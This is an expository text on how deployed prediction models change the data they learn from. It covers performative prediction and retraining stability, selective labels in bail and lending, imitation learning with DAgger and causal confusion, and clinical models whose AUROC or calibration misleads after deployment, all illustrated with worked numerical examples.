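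The invented bank has a different problem, because it acts on a cut-off. Suppose it retrains each year on the previous year's large payments. In the first year after the handover, it releases every large payment, and 4% end in losses. The next model predicts 4%, which is above the 1% cut-off, so the bank holds them all and records no losses. The model after that predicts 0%, and the bank releases them again. No model is stable, because any prediction above 1% leads to a loss rate of 0% and any other prediction leads to a loss rate of 4%. The sensitivity condition fails because moving a prediction from 1.0% to 1.1% changes the loss rate from 4% to 0%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

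Cut-offs of this kind are common. For example, some public schools offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), which mentions this example, shows that an institution can still reach a kind of stability if it keeps the models from every training round and picks one at random for each case. The training procedure must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on the whole history rather than only the latest round meets this requirement. The mixture of models then becomes stable for any distribution map.

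If the bank retrained on all the years since the handover, its models would predict loss rates on large payments of 4%, 2%, 1.3% and 1% for years two to five. The bank would hold large payments in years two to four, release them in year five, and then release them about one year in four. The predictions and the average loss rate both approach 1%, so a mixture that picks one of these models at random for each payment meets the definition of stability. But out of every 1,000 large payments, a bank using this mixture would lose about 10 to fraud, compared with 2 under the human reviewers, and would hold about 720 of the 960 honest ones.

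Where retraining fails, a different search method may still find a single stable model. With one parameter, algebra is enough, as in the case of −2. With many parameters, the search can be much harder. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

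Several institutions may deploy models that affect the same people. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem for this case that requires the squares of the institutions' factors εβ/γ to sum to less than 1. Four lenders with a factor of 0.5 each would fail this condition, though each would meet it alone. The result for random mixtures needs no such condition.

### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set, 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they held.

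In each round, the lender fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Every applicant then shifted each of the three features by ε times its coefficient, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. This rule follows if applicants weigh a lower score against a penalty that grows with the square of each change. The changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted, so they only manipulated the score.

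Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. In a version with only two features, small values of ε led to a stable model close to the optimal one, while large values made the models oscillate. Of the values tested, the theorem guaranteed convergence only at 0.01, so retraining can converge even when ε is well outside the range the theorem covers.

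The records were real, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants respond and chose how strong the response would be. The results therefore confirm how the mechanism works but don't show how strongly actual borrowers react to a lender's model. The simulated lender also learned the outcome for every applicant, including those it would have turned down, and the simulation had no loan officers for the model to replace.

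### Stable models with high performative risk

The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models can be too wide to be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The data consist of a single number z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where a negative loss is a gain.

Suppose β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.8, which satisfies the condition for convergence. Each retraining then replaces θ with 0.8θ, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually toward 0. The performative risk is −0.3θ², which rises from −0.3 to −0.19 to −0.12 and eventually toward 0, its highest possible value. Each new model is the best fit to the current data, but deploying it changes the data for the worse. If θ can be anything from −10 to 10, the best models have a risk of −30. The bound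 places the stable model within 16 of them, which doesn't help because the actual distance is 10.

In this example, the problem arises whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk has only one minimum if ε is below γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets a further condition. An institution could then find the optimal model through experiments that ordinary retraining does not include, in which it deploys different models and measures how the data change.

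Calibration does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is calibrated to within a tiny margin and very nearly stable. But the squared error is about 0.25, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. A constant forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, with a squared error of only 0.01.

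A constant forecast of 100% would have the same performative risk, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a patient's death, one optimal model leads to 1% of patients dying and the other to 99%. Stability does not guarantee good results either, since a mortality model can be accurate because doctors withdraw treatment from the patients it marks as likely to die. Stability and optimality are both defined in terms of the loss function, and prediction error does not measure whether people are better off. Perdomo notes that an institution can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes directly. It must then decide which outcomes count as good, and it still has to learn how its model affects them.

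### Responses that build up over time

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model on two different dates produces the same data. This is doubtful after a handover, because people take time to notice and adjust to the change. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let the data in each round depend on the previous round's data as well as the current model.

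When outcomes depend on the previous outcome as well as the current prediction, retraining converges under a stricter condition, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε limits the response to each. With squared error, the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2. In the paper's example, the outcome is ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the current prediction, plus 1. Retraining sets each prediction equal to the previous outcome, so each new prediction is 2ε times the last, plus 1. With ε = 0.6 and a first prediction of 1, the next ones are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. If outcomes didn't depend on the previous outcome, the predictions would settle at 2.5.

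Brown and colleagues also consider a population in which a fixed share of the data comes to reflect the current model in each round. Suppose that every month a tenth of the fraudsters who still believe the bank has human reviewers learn that the reviewers are gone and triple their attempts. Attempts per 1,000 large payments rise from 40 to about 62 after three months and 97 after a year, and eventually approach 120. A bank that assessed the handover after one quarter would see roughly half the eventual rate of attempts.

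To study unequal access to information, Brown and colleagues extended the credit simulation to three groups. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous model, and the third to the one before that. With ε = 25, the best-informed group received 2.4% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the worst-informed group. When the lender retrained only after all the groups had caught up, the difference was 2.1%. Waiting reduced retraining but took more rounds overall.

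They add that an institution controls its loss function but has no clear way to verify that a fixed response map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. The theorems therefore show only that retraining is sensible if the world responds weakly enough.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

In many settings the response is not weak. On a video platform, for example, most of a video's viewing may come from how prominently the platform displays it. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can still converge to something meaningful if part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

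Let f(X) be the deployed prediction for a case X, and suppose that

average outcome = s(X) + k × f(X).

The stable signal s(X) is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and k is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt calls this strength β, which Perdomo and colleagues use for smoothness.) Ordinary retraining replaces the prediction f with s + kf, so predictions grow without limit under repeated retraining if k is above 1. Hardt adds a penalty, r × f(X)², to the squared error. This changes the new prediction to (s + kf)/(1 + r), and retraining converges to s/(1 + r − k) if k lies between −(1 + r) and 1 + r.

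In one example, the feedback is 1.5, the penalty is 1, and people would watch one video for 3 minutes and another for 1 minute if predictions had no effect. Retraining starts from a prediction of zero.

| Minutes | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable signal | 3 | 1 |
| Retraining without a penalty | 3, 7.5, 14.25, … | 1, 2.5, 4.75, … |
| Stable model without a penalty, s/(1 − 1.5) | −6 | −2 |
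| Retraining with the penalty | 1.5, 2.63, 3.47, … | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, … |
| Limit with the penalty, s/(2 − 1.5) | 6 | 2 |
| Actual viewing at that limit | 12 | 4 |

Without the penalty, the only stable model predicts negative viewing times and ranks the worse video first. With the penalty, retraining settles on predictions that rank the videos correctly and keep the ratio of 3 to 1, but they are only half the actual viewing times because the penalty reduces them by a factor of 1 + r. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. A video platform may need only the ranking, but a bank that holds payments whose risk exceeds 1% also needs the absolute numbers to be accurate.

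In this simple setting, k and the signal can be recovered from the changes in the predictions. The prediction for video A rises by 1.125 minutes in one round and by 0.844 in the next. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.75, which equals k/(1 + r), so k must be 1.5. The signal can then be calculated from the update rule. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant from round to round.

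Hardt also proves that retraining converges without a penalty if the institution rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This holds for positive feedback of any strength, although strong feedback slows convergence. If clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, the error in the ranking direction (measured by the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal) shrinks by at least a tenth per round. Reducing it a hundredfold could take 44 rounds. Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models that learn partly from text generated by earlier models.

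The ranking is correct when feedback is equally strong for every case, but it can fail when feedback varies, which Hardt's formulas also cover. If k is 0.5 for video A and 1.8 for video B, the same penalty gives limits of 3/1.5 = 2 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the worse video ranks first. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Feedback seems likely to vary after a handover, because a model's decision to block, treat or refuse affects some cases much more than others.

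### How well the theory fits replacement

These theorems describe replacing one model with another, not the handover from human reviewers to a model. Reviewers use information that the records lack, so no choice of θ reproduces their decisions. Sensitivity therefore does not limit how much the data change when the first model takes over.

The convergence theorem still applies afterwards, because it holds from any starting point. With a factor of 0.2, starting a hundred times further from the stable model adds only about three rounds. But each round lasts as long as it takes to observe outcomes, which is six months for the Allegheny hotline's measure of repeat referrals and can be years for a loan. In the meantime, a poorly fitted model makes all the decisions. The invented bank suffers its extra fraud losses in the first round, whether or not retraining later converges.

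Missing outcomes are a more basic difficulty. Hardt's proof assumes common support, which means that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data under every model, however rarely. Selective labels break this condition if a lender refuses a whole group of applicants. Every prediction for that group then fits the data equally well, so retraining cannot correct a mistaken one. If the lender wrongly expects self-employed applicants to default and refuses them all, its model can be stable and remain wrong about them indefinitely. Stripe's permanent experiment keeps such cases in the data.

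A stability check can still be useful after a handover. If the bank retrained after one year, its predicted loss rate for large payments would jump from 0.2% to 4%, a clear sign that the reviewers had been shaping the old records. If there were no jump, that would not show that the model does as well as the reviewers it replaced, because both definitions compare models only with other models. The reviewers could tell most frauds from honest payments, but their policy is not among the models the bank can choose from, which can only release all the large payments or hold them all.

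## What human records cannot teach a model

Retraining cannot recover much of what the bank's reviewers knew, because it never entered the records. Records of human decisions also lack outcomes for actions people did not take, which limits models that predict outcomes. Models that copy decisions are also limited, because the records contain few of the situations that people's good decisions prevented.

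### Selective labels in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial, based partly on the risk that the defendant will not come back to court if released. A model could estimate that risk from past cases, but *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, points out that a court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases them.

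Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 700 defendants and detains 300. Of the 700, 70 miss their court date. The judge might have chosen whom to detain in any of three ways, all of which would leave identical records:

| How the judge chose | Failures among the 700 released (recorded) | Failures among the 300 detained, had they gone free (never recorded) | Failure rate if everyone went free |
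|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70 (10%) | 30 (10%) | 10% |
| By real warning signs | 70 (10%) | 120 (40%) | 19% |
| By misleading signs | 70 (10%) | 15 (5%) | 8.5% |

The records alone put the overall failure rate anywhere between 7%, if all 300 would have returned, and 37%, if none would.

Comparing defendants with identical files does not solve this problem, because the judge also sees the defendant in person and hears from the lawyers, and little of this reaches the file. If the judge released a man whose family had come to court and detained another with the same charge and history, the first man's return is weak evidence of whether the second would have returned. In the second row of the table, a model fitted to the released defendants might predict 30 failures among the 300 who were detained, but there would be 120 if the model replaced the judge and released them.

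Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system should improve.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In some courts, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records contain outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have detained.

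Suppose the judge in the table is strict, and a lenient colleague also hears 1,000 cases. The colleague releases 900 defendants, and 126 of them miss court. That is 200 more releases and 56 more failures than the strict judge had, which suggests that about 28% of the extra 200 failed. Chance variation aside, at least 12.6% of all defendants would fail if released, compared with 10% of those the strict judge released, so the strict judge cannot have chosen at random or by misleading signs. The upper limit on the failure rate for all defendants falls from 37% to 22.6%.

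The same comparison can test a model through a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. Researchers start with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know. They rank these defendants by the model's predicted risk and set aside the riskiest 200, as if the model had detained them. That leaves 700, the number the strict judge released. If the 200 include 80 of the 126 failures, 46 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 70.

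Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York City. They found that the additional defendants whom stricter judges detained came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from those with the next-highest risk. In a simulation of a complete release rule, they estimated that a model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The simulation needs stronger assumptions than contraction because it had to estimate outcomes for people whom judges had detained.

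Contraction depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. If lenient judges tend to receive easier cases, the comparison favours the model. Contraction also counts only the outcome that researchers measure, but a judge may have detained someone for another reason, such as protecting a witness.

A further limit, which matters more for replacement, is that the test only shows how well a model chooses among people a human has already screened. In the example, the model never decides about the 100 people the lenient judge detained, but a model that replaced the judge would decide about all 1,000.

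Economists sometimes try to close this gap by extrapolating to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The failure rate among released defendants was 10% when a judge released 70% of all defendants and 14% when a judge released 90%. A straight line through those points gives 16% at full release, which implies 34 failures among the last 100 of 1,000 defendants. But the true relationship may be curved, and the records are consistent with any number of failures from 0 to 100 among those last defendants.

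### Whether the judges' extra information helps

Judges have information that models lack, but this is a reason to keep judges only if they use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

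According to Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. Rambachan found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximization, meaning they did not fit a consistent weighing of accurately judged risks.

These results suggest that a court could replace many bail judges without losing much predictive accuracy, although it would also lose the few who outperform the algorithm. They are weak evidence about professions with better feedback, such as fraud review. A fraud reviewer can often phone the customer and learn within minutes whether a transaction was fraudulent, while a bail judge may never hear what happened to a defendant.

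### The overlap condition

The lenient judge's records help only because that judge released people whom others would have detained. The general requirement is overlap. If the learned policy will take action d in cases with recorded facts x, the historical policy must sometimes have taken that action in such cases:

P(D = d | X = x) > 0.

If no judge ever released a defendant on a murder charge, no method can estimate their failure rate from the records alone. Similarly, a lender that refuses every self-employed applicant never learns whether they would repay.

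Weak overlap also makes estimates unreliable. A standard correction weights each released defendant by 1 divided by the probability of release. If judges release one in ten people of a certain kind, each person released counts ten times. If they release one in a thousand, each counts a thousand times, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that one person returned to court. Stripe's twentyfold weights follow the same rule.

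When experts nearly always agree, this correction fails even if the files contain everything the experts saw. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using their agreement in place of the missing outcome. If nearly every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, developers add such defendants to the training data, labeled as failures. The model can then learn what the judges seem to know, but if they agree out of shared habit, it learns the habit. The paper suggests using the added labels for evaluation when it is unclear whether the experts are right.

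At the invented bank, reviewers checked every large payment, so the records contain no unreviewed ones. The bank could still calculate the 4% fraud rate by dividing the 0.2% loss rate by the 5% of frauds that reviewers missed. But it had to get the 5% from a source other than the loss records.

### Why small copying errors compound

Training a model to copy human decisions avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because every case has a recorded decision. But when each decision affects the next situation, a small error can put the model in a situation the records don't cover. For example, a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane leaves no record of how to steer back from the verge, so a model trained on that driver's decisions has nothing to copy when it drifts.

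Imitation learning is the study of such copying. Its simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict an expert's action in each situation the expert met. Let ε now be the model's error rate, the share of those situations in which it chooses a different action from the expert. Let T be the number of consecutive decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1.

If a model has at most an ε chance of error on each decision, its chance of at least one error in T decisions is at most εT. After an error, the model may face unfamiliar situations and do badly for the rest of the sequence, which adds at most T to the total loss. The expected extra loss is therefore at most εT × T = εT². *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound of this form. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon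 and Bagnell, 2010) notes that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

For an error rate of 1%, the middle column below shows the expected number of bad steps when the model never recovers from its first error:

| Decisions in a row | Expected errors if they do not compound (εT) | Expected bad steps if the model never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
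| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

When a single decision settles the case, as a bail decision nearly does, T is 1 and nothing compounds. Hourly adjustments to a patient's treatment are different because each one affects the patient's condition at the next.

### Labelling the copy's own situations

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a video game kart by copying a human player. More data did not improve its performance, because most of the human's laps were alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes.

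Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), puts the learner in control while the expert supplies the answers:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers fit a model to the expert's actions.
2. The model performs the task, which takes it into situations of its own making.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit the model again.
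5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the model that performs best in validation.

The guarantee for this method uses a different error rate, ε, which is how often the model departs from the expert in the situations the model itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the model replaces the expert one step at a time, each further step under the model's control adds at most u times the chance that the model errs at that step. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uεT.

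If u is 3, a 1% error rate over 100 decisions adds at most 3 to the cost, while the bound for plain imitation is 100. This improvement requires mistakes that can be repaired. If even the expert could not recover from a wrong action, u could be as large as T, and the bound would again be εT².

DAgger also needs a model that can match the expert across all the situations collected. If the expert relies on information the model lacks, some error remains no matter how many rounds the developers run. The formal result requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. It also requires a training method with no regret, the same property Farina and Perdomo used to obtain stable mixtures.

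In the kart experiment, each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the DAgger model never fell off the track. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method starts with the expert making every decision and gradually shifts control to the learned policy. After 20 rounds, it still fell off about twice a lap, partly because it chose at random among several models, some of them poor.

Ross and colleagues ran a similar test on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A model trained only on the program's play often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of what to do there. Models that were also trained on situations they had reached themselves eventually learned to get free.

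### How far the quadratic bound applies

Later theory shows that plain imitation can do much better than εT² suggests. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues on models trained with log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most about

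T × log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. With 1,000 candidates, 100 decisions per run and 10,000 runs, this is about 0.07. Doubling the length of the task only doubles it.

The same summary cites a proof that the performance gap must grow as T²/n in some simple settings. The two results are compatible because, if a policy can follow a different rule at every step, the number of candidate policies grows so quickly with T that log|Π| adds a second factor of T.

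Foster and colleagues also assume that the candidate policies include the expert's own. This is plausible when one program copies another but doubtful when a model copies human reviewers who used information missing from the records.

Errors can also compound exponentially rather than quadratically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes proofs that this happens in some continuous control problems, such as steering a machine, whatever learning procedure developers use. If a deviation of 1 millimetre doubled at each step, it would exceed a metre after ten steps. One remedy is to have the model commit to several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that the model then has to respond to unfamiliar situations less often.

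Most decisions that institutions hand to models are choices among a few options, such as approve, refuse or refer, so the milder results for discrete actions are probably the better guide. The exceptions are tasks with a continuous range of choices, such as setting a drug dose.

### Causal confusion

A model trained to copy an expert can also fail because it relies on a trace of the expert's action instead of the reason the expert acted. Researchers call this causal confusion, a term from a 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues.

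Suppose the bank's reviewers open a case file whenever they stop a payment, and the records include a field for the case number. Of the 1,000 large payments, only the 38 that reviewers stopped have a case number. A model that holds every payment with a case number would match the reviewers' decisions on all 1,000. After the handover, nobody opens case files, so the field stays empty and the model releases every payment, including all 40 frauds.

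A developer would probably notice a case number and remove it, but could more easily miss traces of the human review such as a payment's processing time, which is longer when a reviewer hesitates. Adding more inputs can therefore improve a model's test results but make it perform worse in use.

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study a related problem in medicine. Clinicians respond to how ill a patient is, but the records contain only imperfect signs of illness, such as laboratory values that also depend on how a hospital calibrates its devices. A model trained to imitate clinicians at one hospital may therefore choose badly at another, even if clinicians at both would make the same decisions. More data from the first hospital does not remove the error. Excluding the measurements does not reliably remove it either, because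 patients who look the same in the remaining data may be more ill at one hospital than at the other.

The method uses the measurements to infer what clinicians would do if the hidden condition did not vary with the recorded facts. It was more robust than plain copying on partly simulated patient data. It requires assumptions about how the measurements relate to the illness, but no further help from experts.

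DAgger lets developers correct causal confusion more directly. If the bank showed its reviewers some of the payments the model released, they would label some of them "stop" even though the case-number field was empty. Retraining on those labels would weaken the false rule.

### A measurement from a video game

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders*, measured how often a small model departs from the script it was trained to copy. The script played a scene from the shooting game Doom using the enemies' exact coordinates. The model read a short text description of the scene and learned from 300 of the script's games.

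The copy chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time in situations from the teacher's games, but only 88.8% of the time in 60 games it played itself. An ordinary test on the teacher's data would therefore have underestimated its rate of disagreement by a factor of seven. About half of the situation descriptions in the copy's own games appeared nowhere in its training data, compared with 8% of those in teacher games held back for validation.

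In a later test, which imposed the same delays on every player, the copy disagreed with the teacher in 22.7% of its own decisions. Two rounds of DAgger reduced this to 14.9%, and the gap in shooting accuracy between copy and teacher fell from 5.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

Extra data alone did not explain the improvement. Shin and colleagues trained another copy on the same number of additional examples, all from the teacher's own games, and it hit with 77.2% of its shots, compared with 84.8% for the DAgger model.

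DAgger did not help in a second scene, where the teacher was a poor player and the original copy already outscored it. Training on a teacher's labels makes a model act more like that teacher, which is useful only if the teacher is good. The teacher was a script that always followed the same rules, so the study cannot show how large the gap would be for a copy of human reviewers, who may disagree with one another.

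### The teacher has to stay

DAgger works only if the expert remains available after the model starts making decisions. The two rounds in the Doom study used 92,725 labels, which were easy to get because a script supplied them. A person spending ten seconds on each label would need about 258 hours. An institution could label only a sample, but it would still need people able to do the work, and their skill may fade once they no longer make the decisions.

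Experts who know more than the model can be especially useful at this stage. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained models to assign patients to physicians by copying optimisation programs. Interactive labelling helped mainly when the program had full information that the model lacked. When the program faced the same uncertainty as the model, a single set of demonstrations was usually enough. If this carries over to people, institutions whose staff rely on unrecorded information would lose the most by dismissing those staff at the handover.

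Keeping human experts involved does not solve the problem of selective labels. A judge who reviews a model's decisions can say which defendants they would have released, but not whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. To find out, the court would have to release some of the people it would otherwise detain.

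## Simulated deployments of clinical models

Hospitals face a similar difficulty to the court, because they can seldom withhold a treatment just to learn what would have happened without it. Much of the research on deployed clinical models therefore uses simulations and invented examples. Researchers choose how doctors respond to a prediction and how that response changes the outcome, which lets them follow a model through many rounds of use and retraining.

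### A harmful model with a rising AUROC

A hospital may reserve a treatment for patients whose predicted probability of some outcome exceeds a threshold. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues compare this kind of rule with the historical policy. They call a model harmful to a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes under the rule than under the historical policy, and self-fulfilling if the model's AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before.

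In the paper's main example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model bases its prediction on how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

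Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the centre used to treat all of them:

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% | 0.71 |

When everyone receives treatment, there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which make 10,000 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model ranks 3,600 of these pairs correctly and ties on 4,800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 2,400)/10,000 = 0.60. Under the new rule, there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths. The model ranks 4,800 of the 9,600 pairs correctly and ties on 4,000, so the AUROC rises to 0.71. A centre that monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved, although 20 more people had died.

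Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook, on the grounds that it would be futile. Using the score could harm these patients if the treatment would in fact help them, and a high AUROC does not rule that out.

The rise in AUROC follows from a general result. If a treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall. A second result is that a model does harm exactly when its rule takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a damaging one. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the historical records, so further validation on those records cannot show that a model is safe to act on.

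Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the AUROC before and after deployment for many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. Some harmful deployments raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. This also happened with treatments that helped one group and hurt the other.

### Reading harm or benefit from the AUROC

In this simple setting, only one of the two groups gets different treatment after deployment. The change in AUROC therefore shows whether that group's outcomes improved or worsened:

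| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Historical policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In the first row, the radiotherapy example, patients with slow tumours get the same care as before, so the gap between the groups can widen only if patients with fast tumours do worse. In the last row, high-risk patients gain a treatment. If it succeeds, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the model separates the groups less well.

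The table applies only to a single yes-or-no feature and a historical policy that treated everyone or no one. The second condition is rarely met when a model takes over from doctors, because doctors usually treat some patients of each kind. Suppose that radiotherapy raised survival by 20 percentage points for both kinds of tumour, and that doctors had been treating a random half of each group. Survival would have been 50% for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. Under the new rule it would be 60% and 20%. The AUROC would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, as before, but overall survival would stay at 40%.

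The table also assumes that nothing else changed between the two periods. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking, after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation, whether the model may have done harm.

### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration is harder to preserve. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% of them survive under the new rule. A second theorem shows that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment stays the same or changing it doesn't affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

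That conclusion holds for the predicted outcome but not necessarily for everything else patients care about. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, the centre could have withdrawn it from those patients instead. Survival would have stayed at 50% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

The theorem still poses a problem for regulators. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that follows this guidance might withdraw a model because its predictions no longer match outcomes, even if the mismatch arose because patients are doing better.

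### Models that are victims of their own success

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

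Suppose the model flags 100 patients with a 40% risk of low blood pressure and leaves 100 others with a 10% risk unflagged. Without warnings, 50 of the 200 patients would develop low blood pressure. If the doctors' response halves the risk among the flagged patients, the number falls to 30. The AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the model appears to overestimate risk in flagged patients twofold.

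A prognostic model looks worse when doctors respond to its predictions more consistently and when the treatment works better. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh gave this problem its usual name in a 2019 article, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. Sperrin and colleagues argued the same year that preventing it requires explicit causal reasoning.

However, poor calibration after deployment does not by itself show that a model has succeeded. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare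 may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients, which would produce this pattern even if nobody had acted on the score.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

A hospital that sees its model overestimating risk will be tempted to retrain it on recent patients. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this retraining naive updating when developers ignore the old model's effect on the new data. They prove that the scores may converge to a point where they predict their own effect or end up alternating between two values.

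Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk under ordinary care, and doctors give extra care in proportion to the model's score, cutting the risk by 30% when the score is 60% and by 20% when it is 40%. The first model gives a score of 60%, and the extra care brings the risk down to 42%. The retrained model therefore predicts 42%, so doctors give less extra care and the risk rises to 47%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual risks both settle at about 46%. The final model predicts the recorded outcomes accurately, but patients are worse off than they were under the first model.

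If doctors instead act only on scores above 50%, and their care cuts the risk to 20%, successive models predict 60%, 20%, 60% and 20%. With every second model, the patients get no extra care, just as the invented bank released all its large payments every second year. Liley and colleagues also show that performance can worsen even if developers use a better method to fit the model at each update.

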